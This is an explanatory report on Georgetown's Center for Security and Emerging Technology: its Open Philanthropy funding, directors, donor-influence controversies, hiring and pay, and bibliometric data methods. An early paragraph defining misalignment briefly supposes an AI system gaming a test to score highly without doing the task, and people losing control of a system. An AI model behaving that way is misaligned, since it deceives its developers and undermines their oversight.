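# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology: its funding, staff, data methods and choice of subjects

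## What CSET is, and who paid for it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and they write mainly for people in the United States government. Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence community's research agency, opened the center in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Georgetown called CSET the largest center in the country for AI and policy when it announced the launch. The center later became known for studies of AI talent, China's AI sector and computer chip supply chains.

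About 50 people work at CSET. The staff used to be larger, with 63 full-time employees and 37 student interns from Georgetown listed in its fifth-anniversary annual report (CSET, 2023). Helen Toner, the director, told Fast Company in remarks CSET republished that the organization has four teams. The analysis team contains the main researchers, and Toner called the data team the core of CSET's "evidence-driven, data-driven model". The other two teams handle operations and external affairs. CSET says it has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis.

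CSET writes for legislators and their staff, military leaders and executive branch officials. By its own count, its researchers gave more than 300 briefings in 2023 and testified eight times. In a statement about its 2021 funding, CSET said that reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service, among others, had cited its work. Such counts are good evidence of access, but they don't show whether any briefing changed a decision.

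Bibliometrics measures research activity using publication records, which show who wrote a paper, where the authors work and which later papers cite it. An analyst who wants to know whether China is gaining on the United States in computer vision can count the papers on that subject by the authors' countries, then check whose papers other researchers cite most. The method covers only published work, so it misses secret military work and much company research.

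Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In a mild case, a system learns to get a high score on a test without doing the task its developers wanted. In the worst case, people lose control of a system that acts against their interests. Misalignment differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants, and from rivalry between states, where the concern is which state has the better system.

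### The directors

Matheny led CSET for about two years. From 2015 to 2018 he had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced that he was leaving for the White House. He took posts in both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021).

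Dewey Murdick, the center's director of data science, became interim director and later permanent director. He ran CSET for nearly five years, according to CSET (2025), the newsletter that reported his departure. CSET then appointed Toner as interim executive director from September 2, 2025. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and spent time in Beijing before joining CSET, where she directed strategy. Her appointment became permanent in June 2026, and Georgetown University's staff profile, *Helen Toner*, lists her as executive director.

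All three directors belonged to the founding team of 2019, so the center has never had a leader from outside. The most recent change of director led to a review of the center's plans. In a letter in the annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026), Toner named four priorities for the coming year: the American and Chinese technology sectors, the responsible use of AI in national security, a new data project called ATLAS, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. Toner described the last as an expansion of the center's existing focus.

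### The argument for the founding grant

Open Philanthropy announced the grant on February 28, 2019, in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, a short notice by its program officer Luke Muehlhauser (2019). *Georgetown University*, a longer Open Philanthropy page, gives the reasons for the grant. Muehlhauser and CSET's staff both reviewed that page before publication. The $55 million was to cover five years, or $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was large compared with its other individual grants, and said this was partly because a new center needs a long commitment.

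Open Philanthropy counted AI among the few areas of science that might change the world. It expected the effects to be good on the whole, with dangers from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse. If research kept up its pace, calls for governments to act would become more frequent. Governments might then put large sums into AI or regulate it, and either could do good or harm depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. That uncertainty gave a donor little reason to back a particular law, but it could still pay for advisers who would understand the technology when governments had to decide. Open Philanthropy thought this was one of the most promising things it could do about AI.

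The funder also thought that national security and foreign policy officials in Washington often concentrate on having better technology than a rival and treat that superiority as the same thing as security. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had written for another think tank, the Center for a New American Security. A country with the best AI in the world can still have an accident with it. Superiority also does nothing to prevent what Danzig called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that aren't found in any single component. His example was the First World War, which he regarded as an emergent consequence of technological adaptation.

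Open Philanthropy applied this to AI. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects. The emergent effects it named included arms-race dynamics, in which each side hurries because the other does, and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early for fear that it will soon be unable to attack at all. It went further than saying that superiority is not enough, warning that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". It thought policymakers who understood this would handle the technology more safely, and CSET was meant to help them understand it.

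This is a safety argument for a national security audience. It does not use the word "misalignment", but an AI system that pursues the wrong goal fits easily under accidents, and Open Philanthropy filed the grant under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. A reader of only this part of the page might have expected CSET to spend its first years on AI accidents and crises between armed states.

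CSET's own goals, which Open Philanthropy printed further down the same page, had a different emphasis. The first was to assess global developments in key technologies, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers. The center would also offer those policymakers practical options through reports and briefings, and prepare staff, students and affiliates for important jobs in the policy community. None of these goals concerns accidents. The first amounts to monitoring foreign technology, a familiar task for people who have worked in intelligence. In Georgetown's launch announcement, Matheny likewise justified the center by demand, saying that the need for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply".

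The argument and the goals can be reconciled. Officials may not listen to an organization's warnings until it has answered the questions they already ask, and they would be more likely to heed warnings about accidents from a center with a good reputation on China. However, Open Philanthropy did not spell out this step from reputation to warnings, and the three goals did not require CSET to take it. Whether the grant determined what CSET went on to study is a separate question, and the wording of the goals left its staff wide latitude to choose.

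Open Philanthropy then listed its reservations:

- The risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice about them.
- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on heavy government involvement, and regulation in particular, before it could do any good.
- The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny.
- Any new organization would meet difficulties that nobody had anticipated.

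It still called the grant an "excellent bet" under its "hits-based" framework, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale.

The reservation about Matheny was the most definite of the four. Open Philanthropy had judged that he uniquely combined attention to risk, government experience and national security credentials, and wrote, "Were he to depart, we would need to reconsider our support". He left a little over two years later, with nearly three years of the original grant still to run. Five months after that, with Murdick leading the center, Open Philanthropy awarded it another $38.92 million. This is some evidence that by 2021 the funder valued the organization itself, not only its founder.

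### How the grants add up to $100 million

Open Philanthropy made the first addition in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge. It gave $8 million for general support, which an organization may spend on any of its work. The much larger grant that followed was also for general support, spread over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, lists the award date as August 2021 in its record *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

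CSET itself announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, for a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, also reported $42 million and called it the center's third round of funding. The difference between this figure and $38.92 million is too large to be due to rounding.

A smaller grant probably makes up the difference. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program also gave CSET $3.33 million over three years to study dual-use research in the biosciences, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. Together the two grants come to $42.25 million. This explanation is an inference, because no one at either organization is on record as adding the two grants together, but the figures match closely.

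| Award | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | five years | launch of the center |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | none given | general support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | three years | general support |
| after August 2021 | $3,330,000 | three years | dual-use research in the biosciences |
| Total | $105,250,000 | | |

The total is over $100 million with or without the biosecurity grant. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure, $97 million for 2019 to 2021. That figure adds $55 million and $42 million but omits the $8 million from January 2021.

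Many think tanks depend on a series of project grants, and their researchers write what each grant specifies. Murdick said in CSET's announcement that the center's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He told The Hoya that the first grant was a risk and that the 2021 money validated the model. Tessa Baker, then director of operations, told the newspaper that Open Philanthropy could expand the grant because it could trust CSET to work toward the mission stated in the grant agreement. By these accounts, CSET's researchers chose their topics freely within a mission that the center had agreed with its funder.

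### Donors after the founding money

Murdick wrote in the 2023 annual report that CSET would diversify its funding the following year. The donor list at the back of that report shows why. Open Philanthropy was the only donor in the tier of $100 million and above. The Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation were in the next tier, which had an upper limit of $6 million. CSET publishes ranges rather than exact amounts, but a rough calculation from their limits puts Open Philanthropy's share of all money from listed donors up to the end of 2023 between 82 and 96 percent.

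The list of donors for 2025 is very different. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and Craig Falls, an individual, gave the most, at $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did Hewlett, NobleReach and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and Forterra, which makes self-driving systems for military vehicles, each gave between $15,000 and $100,000. The chip designer Nvidia gave less than $15,000, as did Danzig, whose report had supplied the argument for the founding grant.

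The 2025 list does not include Open Philanthropy, CSET's founding donor, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. CSET therefore reported no new gift from it in the last year that the 2021 agreement covered, though it may still have been spending earlier grants.

CSET's *Funding Policy* includes a cumulative list of donors, which still had Open Philanthropy at the top in September 2026. The highest tier now begins at $10 million, so the list does not show that Open Philanthropy, the founding donor, had given more than ten times that amount. Falls, Google.org, Musk, NobleReach, Hewlett and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. The lower tiers include several AI companies, among them Microsoft and the data-labeling company Scale AI, as well as the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.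 The only government agency listed is the National Science Foundation, which gave between $15,000 and $200,000. It supported a workshop on open science that CSET's data team held in 2025.

Going by the published donor lists, new gifts could have fully replaced Open Philanthropy's money, or funding could have fallen to a sixth of its former level. Open Philanthropy's grants average about $15 million a year over 2019 to 2025. The minimums of the 2025 gift tiers add up to only about $2.4 million. The maximums add up to about $24 million, with Falls and Google.org capped at $10 million each based on the cumulative list. The drop from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to about 50 in 2026 suggests a smaller budget, though staff numbers fall for other reasons too.

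Ordinary foundation grants would be a difficult way to replace Open Philanthropy's funding. The Hewlett Foundation awarded CSET $300,000 for two years in December 2023, according to its grant record *Georgetown University*, and added $275,000 for one year in October 2024. CSET would need more than fifty grants like the second one every year to match what Open Philanthropy used to provide, and each would have its own application and end date.

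CSET has also begun to sell memberships in the CSET Forum to companies, foundations and individuals. Members get early access to reports, invitations to roundtables with researchers and, at the higher levels, private briefings and dinners with the executive director. CSET said the Forum would provide the resources it needed to continue its work.

Corporate gifts raise the question of donor influence in a different form from Open Philanthropy's grants, because Google develops advanced AI and Nvidia sells the chips whose export to China CSET's researchers have studied. Nvidia's gift is too small to matter much to the budget, but Google.org's is among the two largest of its year. Under CSET's written policy, questions from policymakers and the judgment of its own staff determine its research agenda. Employees must disclose outside interests that may overlap with their work. Managers keep the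 disclosures in an internal register and review them twice a year and when new projects begin, and a project leader can require a researcher to stand aside. These rules cover the interests of individuals but do not limit the share of the center's income that one donor may provide. CSET's funding in its first seven years would have broken such a limit.

### The criticism of donor influence

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy. It focused on the fellowship of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the institute's first fellows. When the article appeared, more than a dozen AI fellows held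 such posts. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow in the office.

The story involved CSET, where some Horizon fellows worked. Politico described the center as "funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy", and reported that Murdick had testified to a Senate panel about the long-term risks of AI. Matheny by then headed the RAND Corporation, where Open Philanthropy had given him more than $15 million to spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity research. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in Fortune as one about an organization "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

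The critics Politico quoted made two separate complaints. The first came from Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern with catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

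The second complaint was about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and Muehlhauser, who had investigated the main grants to CSET, sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that a proposal then before the Senate to require licenses for companies that build advanced AI would entrench the few firms able to meet the requirement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of the fellows' funding sources.

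Baker replied for CSET that the center kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed present harms as well as long-term risks. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that many of its grantees did not particularly share its concern with catastrophe, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies like Anthropic and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis.

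Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. That answer is weaker than the others because Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not say what portion of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

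The charge of secrecy is hard to sustain in CSET's case. In 2019 Open Philanthropy published the amount of the founding grant, its doubts and its reasons, including the goal of preparing people for important policy jobs. The charge of influence is stronger, and Baker's reply does not fully answer it. A funder can influence research by choosing people who already share its views, even if it then leaves them completely free. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its approach to doing good, and that CSET shared its caution about regulation. The funder's position on regulation changed between 2019, when it worried that CSET might bring rules on too early, and 2023, when its spokesman was defending rules for the most advanced models.

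The dispute returned in April 2026, this time over chips. Using documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, the Washington Examiner reported that after Matheny joined the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. He then helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI fellows brought in under the Personnel Act might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders.

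The documents also weaken part of the complaint, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary, so the donor was not paying for a White House adviser. The Examiner conceded that a tie to CSET does not show that the center or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often pick people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had reported only to the president and the senior White House staff. He said his aim in his career was to keep America ahead of China in AI and to make AI safe.

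## Whom CSET hires and how its teams work together

Buchanan was on CSET's founding team. Open Philanthropy gave short biographies of eight members of that team when it explained its 2019 grant. Five of them had worked for the federal government, including three who had worked in intelligence.

Matheny, the first director, came from IARPA. Murdick had also worked there, as a program manager and office co-director, and had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Just before joining CSET, he was director of science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organization, where he led statistical and machine learning research for science projects. CSET's data team does related work, using statistics and machine learning to measure scientific research.

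William Hannas had been a senior officer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its Open Source Enterprise, which does open-source analysis (intelligence work using only publicly available material). Earlier he had taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which followed foreign media for the government.

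Toner came from CSET's funder, Open Philanthropy, where she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She had also studied China's AI sector in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had surveyed business leaders and consulted for federal agencies.

The other three were scholars of cybersecurity and law. Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had published a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. Michael Sulmeyer had directed Harvard's Cyber Security Project after planning cyber policy at the Pentagon, where he had also worked on arms control. Jamie Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University, had been chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces and had served on the National Security Council staff.

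None of the eight biographies includes a job at a company or laboratory that builds advanced AI. Murdick's machine learning work came closest, but it was meant for analyzing science. Later senior hires had similar backgrounds. In January 2022 CSET's staff page listed a former National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia and a director of analysis, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, who had led research on military cyber operations at RAND.

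### The staff in 2026

In July 2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people, seven of whom were non-resident fellows or other affiliates. Judging by job title, 23 of the remaining 49 were researchers on the analysis side and 13 worked on data, software, surveys or translation, a ratio of more than one to two. The other 13 included the executive director and the communications and operations staff.

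The most common title on the analysis side was Senior Research Analyst, held by eight people. Only one person was a Research Analyst, which may be why CSET was recruiting several more that summer.

Students do some of the most laborious work. In autumn 2026 CSET was looking for a Georgetown master's student to help classify more than 14,000 pieces of space debris by type and by the country or company responsible. CSET counted 23 student assistants and 10 full-time employees among the 41 people who joined in 2023.

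### Requirements, pay and tests

CSET's job advertisements describe each post in detail. CSET accepted applications for a Data Research Analyst until September 2, 2025. In 2026 it set deadlines of June 1 for a Data Scientist and July 6 for Research Analysts. The Research Fellow entry in the table below comes from an undated advertisement for someone to study the use of AI in national security. The Senior Fellow entry comes from CSET's search for a leader of its new frontier AI team, a post open to candidates at the Research Fellow or Senior Fellow level.

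CSET's research areas are its standing subject teams, which older documents call "lines of research". CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes the duties of the person who leads one. The experience required and the pay are listed in *Georgetown University, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization.

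| Post | Main duties | Degree and experience | Technical skills | Pay | Application tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Analyst | reviews literature, analyzes data, conducts interviews, co-writes reports | bachelor's degree; 2 years or more in research and policy analysis | spreadsheets; one statistical language or program, such as Python, R or Stata | $72,000–80,000 | writing sample |
| Data Research Analyst | leads data analysis for a research area, reviews code, makes charts, writes | bachelor's degree; 3 to 5 years, including 2 of quantitative analysis | SQL, Python, data visualization | $75,000–90,000 | writing sample and coding sample |
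| Data Scientist | builds and maintains datasets, designs methods, interprets results | bachelor's degree in a quantitative field; 2 years or more of quantitative analysis | SQL, Python, code management, cloud computing | $120,000–145,000 | code sample, then a take-home coding exercise |
| Research Fellow | proposes and leads projects, supervises analysts, briefs officials | graduate degree, or 5 years of relevant experience | ability to understand machine learning papers | $100,000–120,000 | writing sample |
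| Senior Fellow | leads research and trains junior staff | graduate degree; 5 years in senior public service or 10 in the private sector | interpreting and visualizing data | $160,000–190,000 | two writing samples |
| Research area lead | sets a team's strategy, helps hire its staff, meets funders | 10 years or more for the national security post | judging AI against operational needs | $160,000–190,000 for the national security post | two writing samples for the frontier AI post |

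SQL is a language for retrieving information from databases, and Python is a general programming language. Data Scientists must pass a telephone interview before they take the coding exercise. CSET used a similar procedure in May 2026 to hire a designer and programmer for its public data tools. It offered $115,000 to $135,000 and asked for seven years' experience and a portfolio.

Programming skill raises pay at CSET more than a graduate degree does. The Data Scientist salary range begins at $120,000, where the Research Fellow range ends, although a Data Scientist needs only a bachelor's degree and two years of quantitative work. A Research Analyst needs the same minimum education and years of experience but earns at least $40,000 less. CSET probably has to pay data scientists more because businesses compete for them, while few employers outside Washington look for people who write good policy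 briefs.

The Data Research Analyst job does not fit this pattern. It also requires SQL and Python, and more years of experience than the Data Scientist job, but its top salary is $30,000 below the Data Scientist's lowest. The advertisements appeared nine months apart, too short a time for general wage growth to explain the gap. A Data Research Analyst who becomes good at building datasets therefore has a strong financial reason to change jobs.

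All applicants must be able to work in the United States without sponsorship from Georgetown, including for a specialty-occupation visa, the usual route for skilled foreign graduates. Permanent residents can apply, but the rule excludes many foreign graduates of American universities, including Chinese citizens who could read technical sources in their own language. In a study of immigration policy, CSET researchers Tina Huang and Zachary Arnold found that some American rules might be making it harder to attract and keep foreign AI researchers.

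### What the advertisements reward

Clear writing matters for almost every research post. CSET prefers a sample of policy research written by the applicant alone, but will accept a two-page class paper. It asks Research Fellows to explain technical subjects plainly and to understand how the American national security agencies relate to one another. The ideal candidate knows bodies such as the National Security Council and the Department of Defense.

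Fellows must be able to read machine learning research but don't have to conduct it. According to the advertisement for the national security fellow, CSET highly values practical experience with machine learning, experience in the national security community, or both. A former Pentagon official who has never programmed could therefore be a strong applicant.

CSET helps such people keep up with the technology. Its researchers hold a weekly meeting, *CSET Reads*, where volunteers present technical papers to colleagues. CSET says they started it out of frustration with a growing backlog of unread research. CSET also runs introductory sessions on policy and the military, which help staff who come from data science.

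CSET's job advertisements seldom ask for experience in training or evaluating large AI models. When CSET sought a frontier AI lead, it listed this experience as one of four kinds of expertise, and candidates needed only one. Its preferred skills for Data Scientists include using large language models to process data. A data scientist might have a model extract the names of universities from a million papers, which is a different job from testing whether the model deceives its users.

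In November 2023, CSET required technical fellows on its AI and cybersecurity team to be able to program in a language such as Python and to know machine learning methods, vulnerability discovery or intrusion detection. It also looked for experience developing or testing real systems. Fellows studying the strategic side of the subject did not need these skills.

CSET does not require its Research Analysts, Research Fellows or Data Scientists to know a foreign language, even for work on China, although Toner has described language skills as central to CSET's approach from the beginning. It can manage without a general requirement because it employs a few language specialists, including Hannas and a translation manager, whose work the other researchers can use.

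### One project from question to briefing

CSET describes itself as a "cross-matrixed" organization. In a matrix, employees belong to one team but also work on projects that other teams lead. CSET's analysts belong to research areas such as biotechnology or the AI workforce, and its data specialists belong to a separate team that serves all of them. The research areas were created after the data team. In a director's letter, CSET said it had organized its analysts by line of research to make the center more manageable. It did this in the same year that it launched the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), its public platform for datasets and interactive tools.

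In a 2025 study, for example, CSET's national security researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to find out which companies and institutions supplied AI to the Chinese military. They used a dataset that CSET had built from procurement documents. CSET's job advertisements indicate who is responsible for each stage of such a project.

A research project usually begins with a proposal from a fellow or the research area lead. The director of analysis then decides with colleagues whether to approve it and how much staff time and money to give it. When CSET advertised the director's post in April 2025, with a salary of $210,000 to $235,000, it wanted someone to balance "bottom-up initiative and top-down resourcing". Cara LaPointe got the job that fall and took charge of a team of more than 25 people.

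In the same advertisement, CSET said that the director should set research priorities in line with the center's intended audience, which included funders. CSET's written policy lists only policymakers' questions and the staff's judgment as influences on the agenda. The two are compatible, since a center can choose its questions freely and still look for ones that a donor will support. But CSET now expects more of its researchers to help with fundraising. In the 2026 advertisements, it asks Research Analysts to support grant proposals and reports to funders, and asks the national security lead to attend meetings with current and prospective donors. The fellowship advertisements from 2023 and early 2024, when Open Philanthropy still provided most of the money, list no such duties.

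After approval, the fellow designs the research with the data team. In March 2024 CSET told applicants for a fellowship on the AI workforce that they would work with that team throughout a project. Together they would identify the data they needed, the data team's share of the work and ways to manage the risks. Planning together early prevents mistakes that could waste months of work. If a fellow wants to compare contracts by value, for example, someone has to check that enough of the documents state a price before anyone collects them all.

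The data scientists then collect the material and put it into a usable form, while the analysts read the literature and conduct interviews. A Research Analyst often writes much of the report and may be its first author. Data Research Analysts check code and calculations, and fellows edit junior colleagues' work for method and tone. The director of analysis arranges review by outside experts and must verify that the recommendations follow from the evidence.

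CSET published the study of Chinese military contracts in September 2025 as *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. According to CSET, the Wall Street Journal covered it as an exclusive. Two CSET researchers, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, wrote about their data in Foreign Policy. In October the center held a conference based partly on the report, with Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as the main speaker. CSET says the report informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, but it does not name a decision that changed as a result.

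CSET first used the dataset for a report on the suppliers, then reused it for a series that began early in 2026 on what the Chinese military wanted to buy. Such reuse would be harder for a think tank that hired a contractor to collect data for a single report.

CSET said in *CSET at Three*, its report on its first three years, that it had carried out nine surveys. A survey specialist and the data team help the researchers write the questions, decide whom to approach and analyze the answers. Georgetown's ethics board must approve each survey. For a survey of Chinese researchers in early 2020, the center also used its translators. Sometimes the data team is a full partner in a product, as with PATHWISE, a tool it built with the workforce researchers to show where the United States trains people in AI and cybersecurity and where employers need them.

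Melissa Flagg, a former senior fellow at CSET, had been the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for research. She said she had more data and analytic ability available there than at the Pentagon. Her comment appeared in CSET's publicity, but she had worked at both places.

### The bridge between data and policy

CSET calls the Data Research Analyst role a "bridge" between its analysts and data scientists. The role exists because an analyst may not know what a dataset leaves out, and a data scientist may not know which distinctions matter to an official. CSET wants people in the role to combine research methods and programming with knowledge of a subject.

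Suppose a fellow asks how many private companies sell AI to the Chinese military. Someone has to decide whether a drone with simple image recognition counts as AI, and whether a company is private if a state investment fund owns a third of it. Either decision could change the answer a lot. A data scientist working alone might choose the definition that is easiest to apply to thousands of documents, while a fellow might choose one that no program can apply. The Data Research Analyst has to find a definition that fits the fellow's question and that a program can apply, and explain its limits in the report.

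CSET designs its hiring process to find people who can do this. Research Analysts and fellows submit a writing sample, Data Scientists submit a coding sample, and the Data Research Analyst post is the only one in the table that requires both.

The person in this role reports to the deputy director of data science, even when working full-time on one research area. The fellows whose numbers they check therefore do not review their performance, which should make it easier for them to say that a result is weak.

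The arrangement's weakness is that few people do this work. The July 2026 staff list included four Data Research Analysts, one of them senior. One of the four, Adrian Thinnyun, was assigned to ETO, which left at most three for the six subject teams in the annual report for 2025. Some teams must therefore share an analyst or deal directly with the data scientists. CSET may also find it hard to keep its analysts, given the difference in pay.

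### Where CSET's people go next

One of CSET's original goals was to prepare people for government, and it still calls itself a "launchpad for future decision-makers". Staff near the end of their time there can apply to spend a year in a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which is how Buchanan went to the White House.

CSET said in early 2022 that it had employed 95 staff and 78 students since its founding, and that 19 former staff and students had moved into public service. That is 11 percent of the total. The share among those who had left was higher, because 53 full-time staff were still at the center. The count does not separate senior White House advisers from junior agency analysts.

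Matheny has had the most prominent career of the center's alumni. After working at the White House, he became president of RAND in July 2022. Mikolic-Torreira had already moved from RAND to CSET and is now a non-resident scholar at the center.

Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, joined CSET in 2019 and became its specialist in chip supply chains. By early 2022 he was working at the National Security Council while still employed by the university. He had already testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and written about the industry the White House was trying to protect, so his case shows how directly research at CSET could lead to a government post.

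Emily Weinstein studied China's technology and its methods of acquiring foreign know-how. In February 2023, as a research fellow, she moderated a discussion with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about government support for chip manufacturing. That month CSET also published a study she wrote with Ngor Luong on American investment in Chinese AI companies. She later worked with Raimondo's department as CSET's Commerce Department Fellow, according to her biography on CSET's alumni pages.

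Junior staff have taken similar routes. Huang arrived in 2019 while studying for a master's degree, spent time in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship, and moved to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI in mid-2021. Cindy Martinez advised officials at the Department of Homeland Security before she came to CSET as a student analyst, and by early 2022 she was working on policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Darrin Gladman, a student analyst from fall 2020, became a data scientist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

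CSET chose these profiles to illustrate its success, so they cannot show how many former employees went to AI companies instead. Some alumni also influence government without working for it. Remco Zwetsloot, for example, co-wrote a CSET study of foreign graduates before he led the Horizon Institute.

In July 2026 CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders* named only one current public service fellow, Josh Goldstein, an AI and cybersecurity researcher working at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies usually pay the salaries of university staff on such placements, but private foundations have begun to support them too, according to a post on the Georgetown provost's blog. If a foundation paid for a CSET researcher to work in government, Senator Cruz's objection to donor influence would be harder to answer than it was in Buchanan's case.

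CSET also lost expertise through these moves. Khan, its main chip specialist, left for the White House just as officials were becoming interested in chips. Of the eight founders Open Philanthropy described, only Toner and Hannas were still on the staff in July 2026, while Sulmeyer remained as an affiliate.

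## How CSET turns publications into evidence

CSET's data team maintains the merged corpus, a collection of scholarly records combined from several databases. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus has more than 280 million articles, including preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. CSET's counts of papers by country usually come from this corpus.

For most articles, the corpus has a description rather than the full text. A complete record gives the title, abstract, year, journal, authors, authors' employers and references, but 51 percent of records have no abstract and 21 percent have no author. Before CSET can use these records to make a statement about a country, it has to remove duplicates, pick out the papers on the subject and establish where the authors worked.

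### The databases

CSET now draws on five sources. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are large free indexes of research. The Lens is a commercial database that also tracks which patents cite which papers. ArXiv is a free website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post preprints. Papers with Code covers machine learning. CSET's software collects new records from all five sources every week.

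Only two of the six databases that CSET combined in 2023, arXiv and Papers with Code, are still on its list. That July, *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) also listed Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). Microsoft had already discontinued its index in 2021, and OpenAlex later took its place. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) no longer listed Dimensions or CNKI. It still listed Web of Science, which CSET has since dropped.

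These changes make it risky to compare CSET reports from different years. If a 2022 report and a 2026 report give different figures for a country's output in 2018, the difference may be due to changes in the databases.

### Removing duplicates

One paper may appear as a preprint on arXiv and again as a conference paper in OpenAlex. If CSET counted both records, it would exaggerate the output of countries whose researchers post many preprints.

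CSET's software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, so that small differences in formatting don't matter. It sets aside any title, abstract or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) that occurs more than ten times. A title such as "Introduction" would otherwise join many unrelated papers. The software then treats two records as the same article if they meet any one of these conditions:

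- They share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references and DOI.
- They share one of those four items, and also the year or the authors' last names.
- They have the same year and almost the same title and abstract. To check this, the software turns each text into a short code that changes little when the text changes little. The two codes may differ in at most two places.

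CSET chose these rules by testing several versions on pairs of records that people had already marked as true or false duplicates. The rules work less well when a record has few details, or when one database gives the title in Chinese and another in English. CSET is therefore more likely to double-count papers by researchers whose work appears in two languages.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

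Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AI, so CSET relies on the labels they give their own papers. Authors who post on arXiv choose subject categories, and volunteer editors check their choices. CSET counts six of these categories as AI: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, robotics and multiagent systems (several programs acting together). It uses papers outside all six as examples of research that is not AI.

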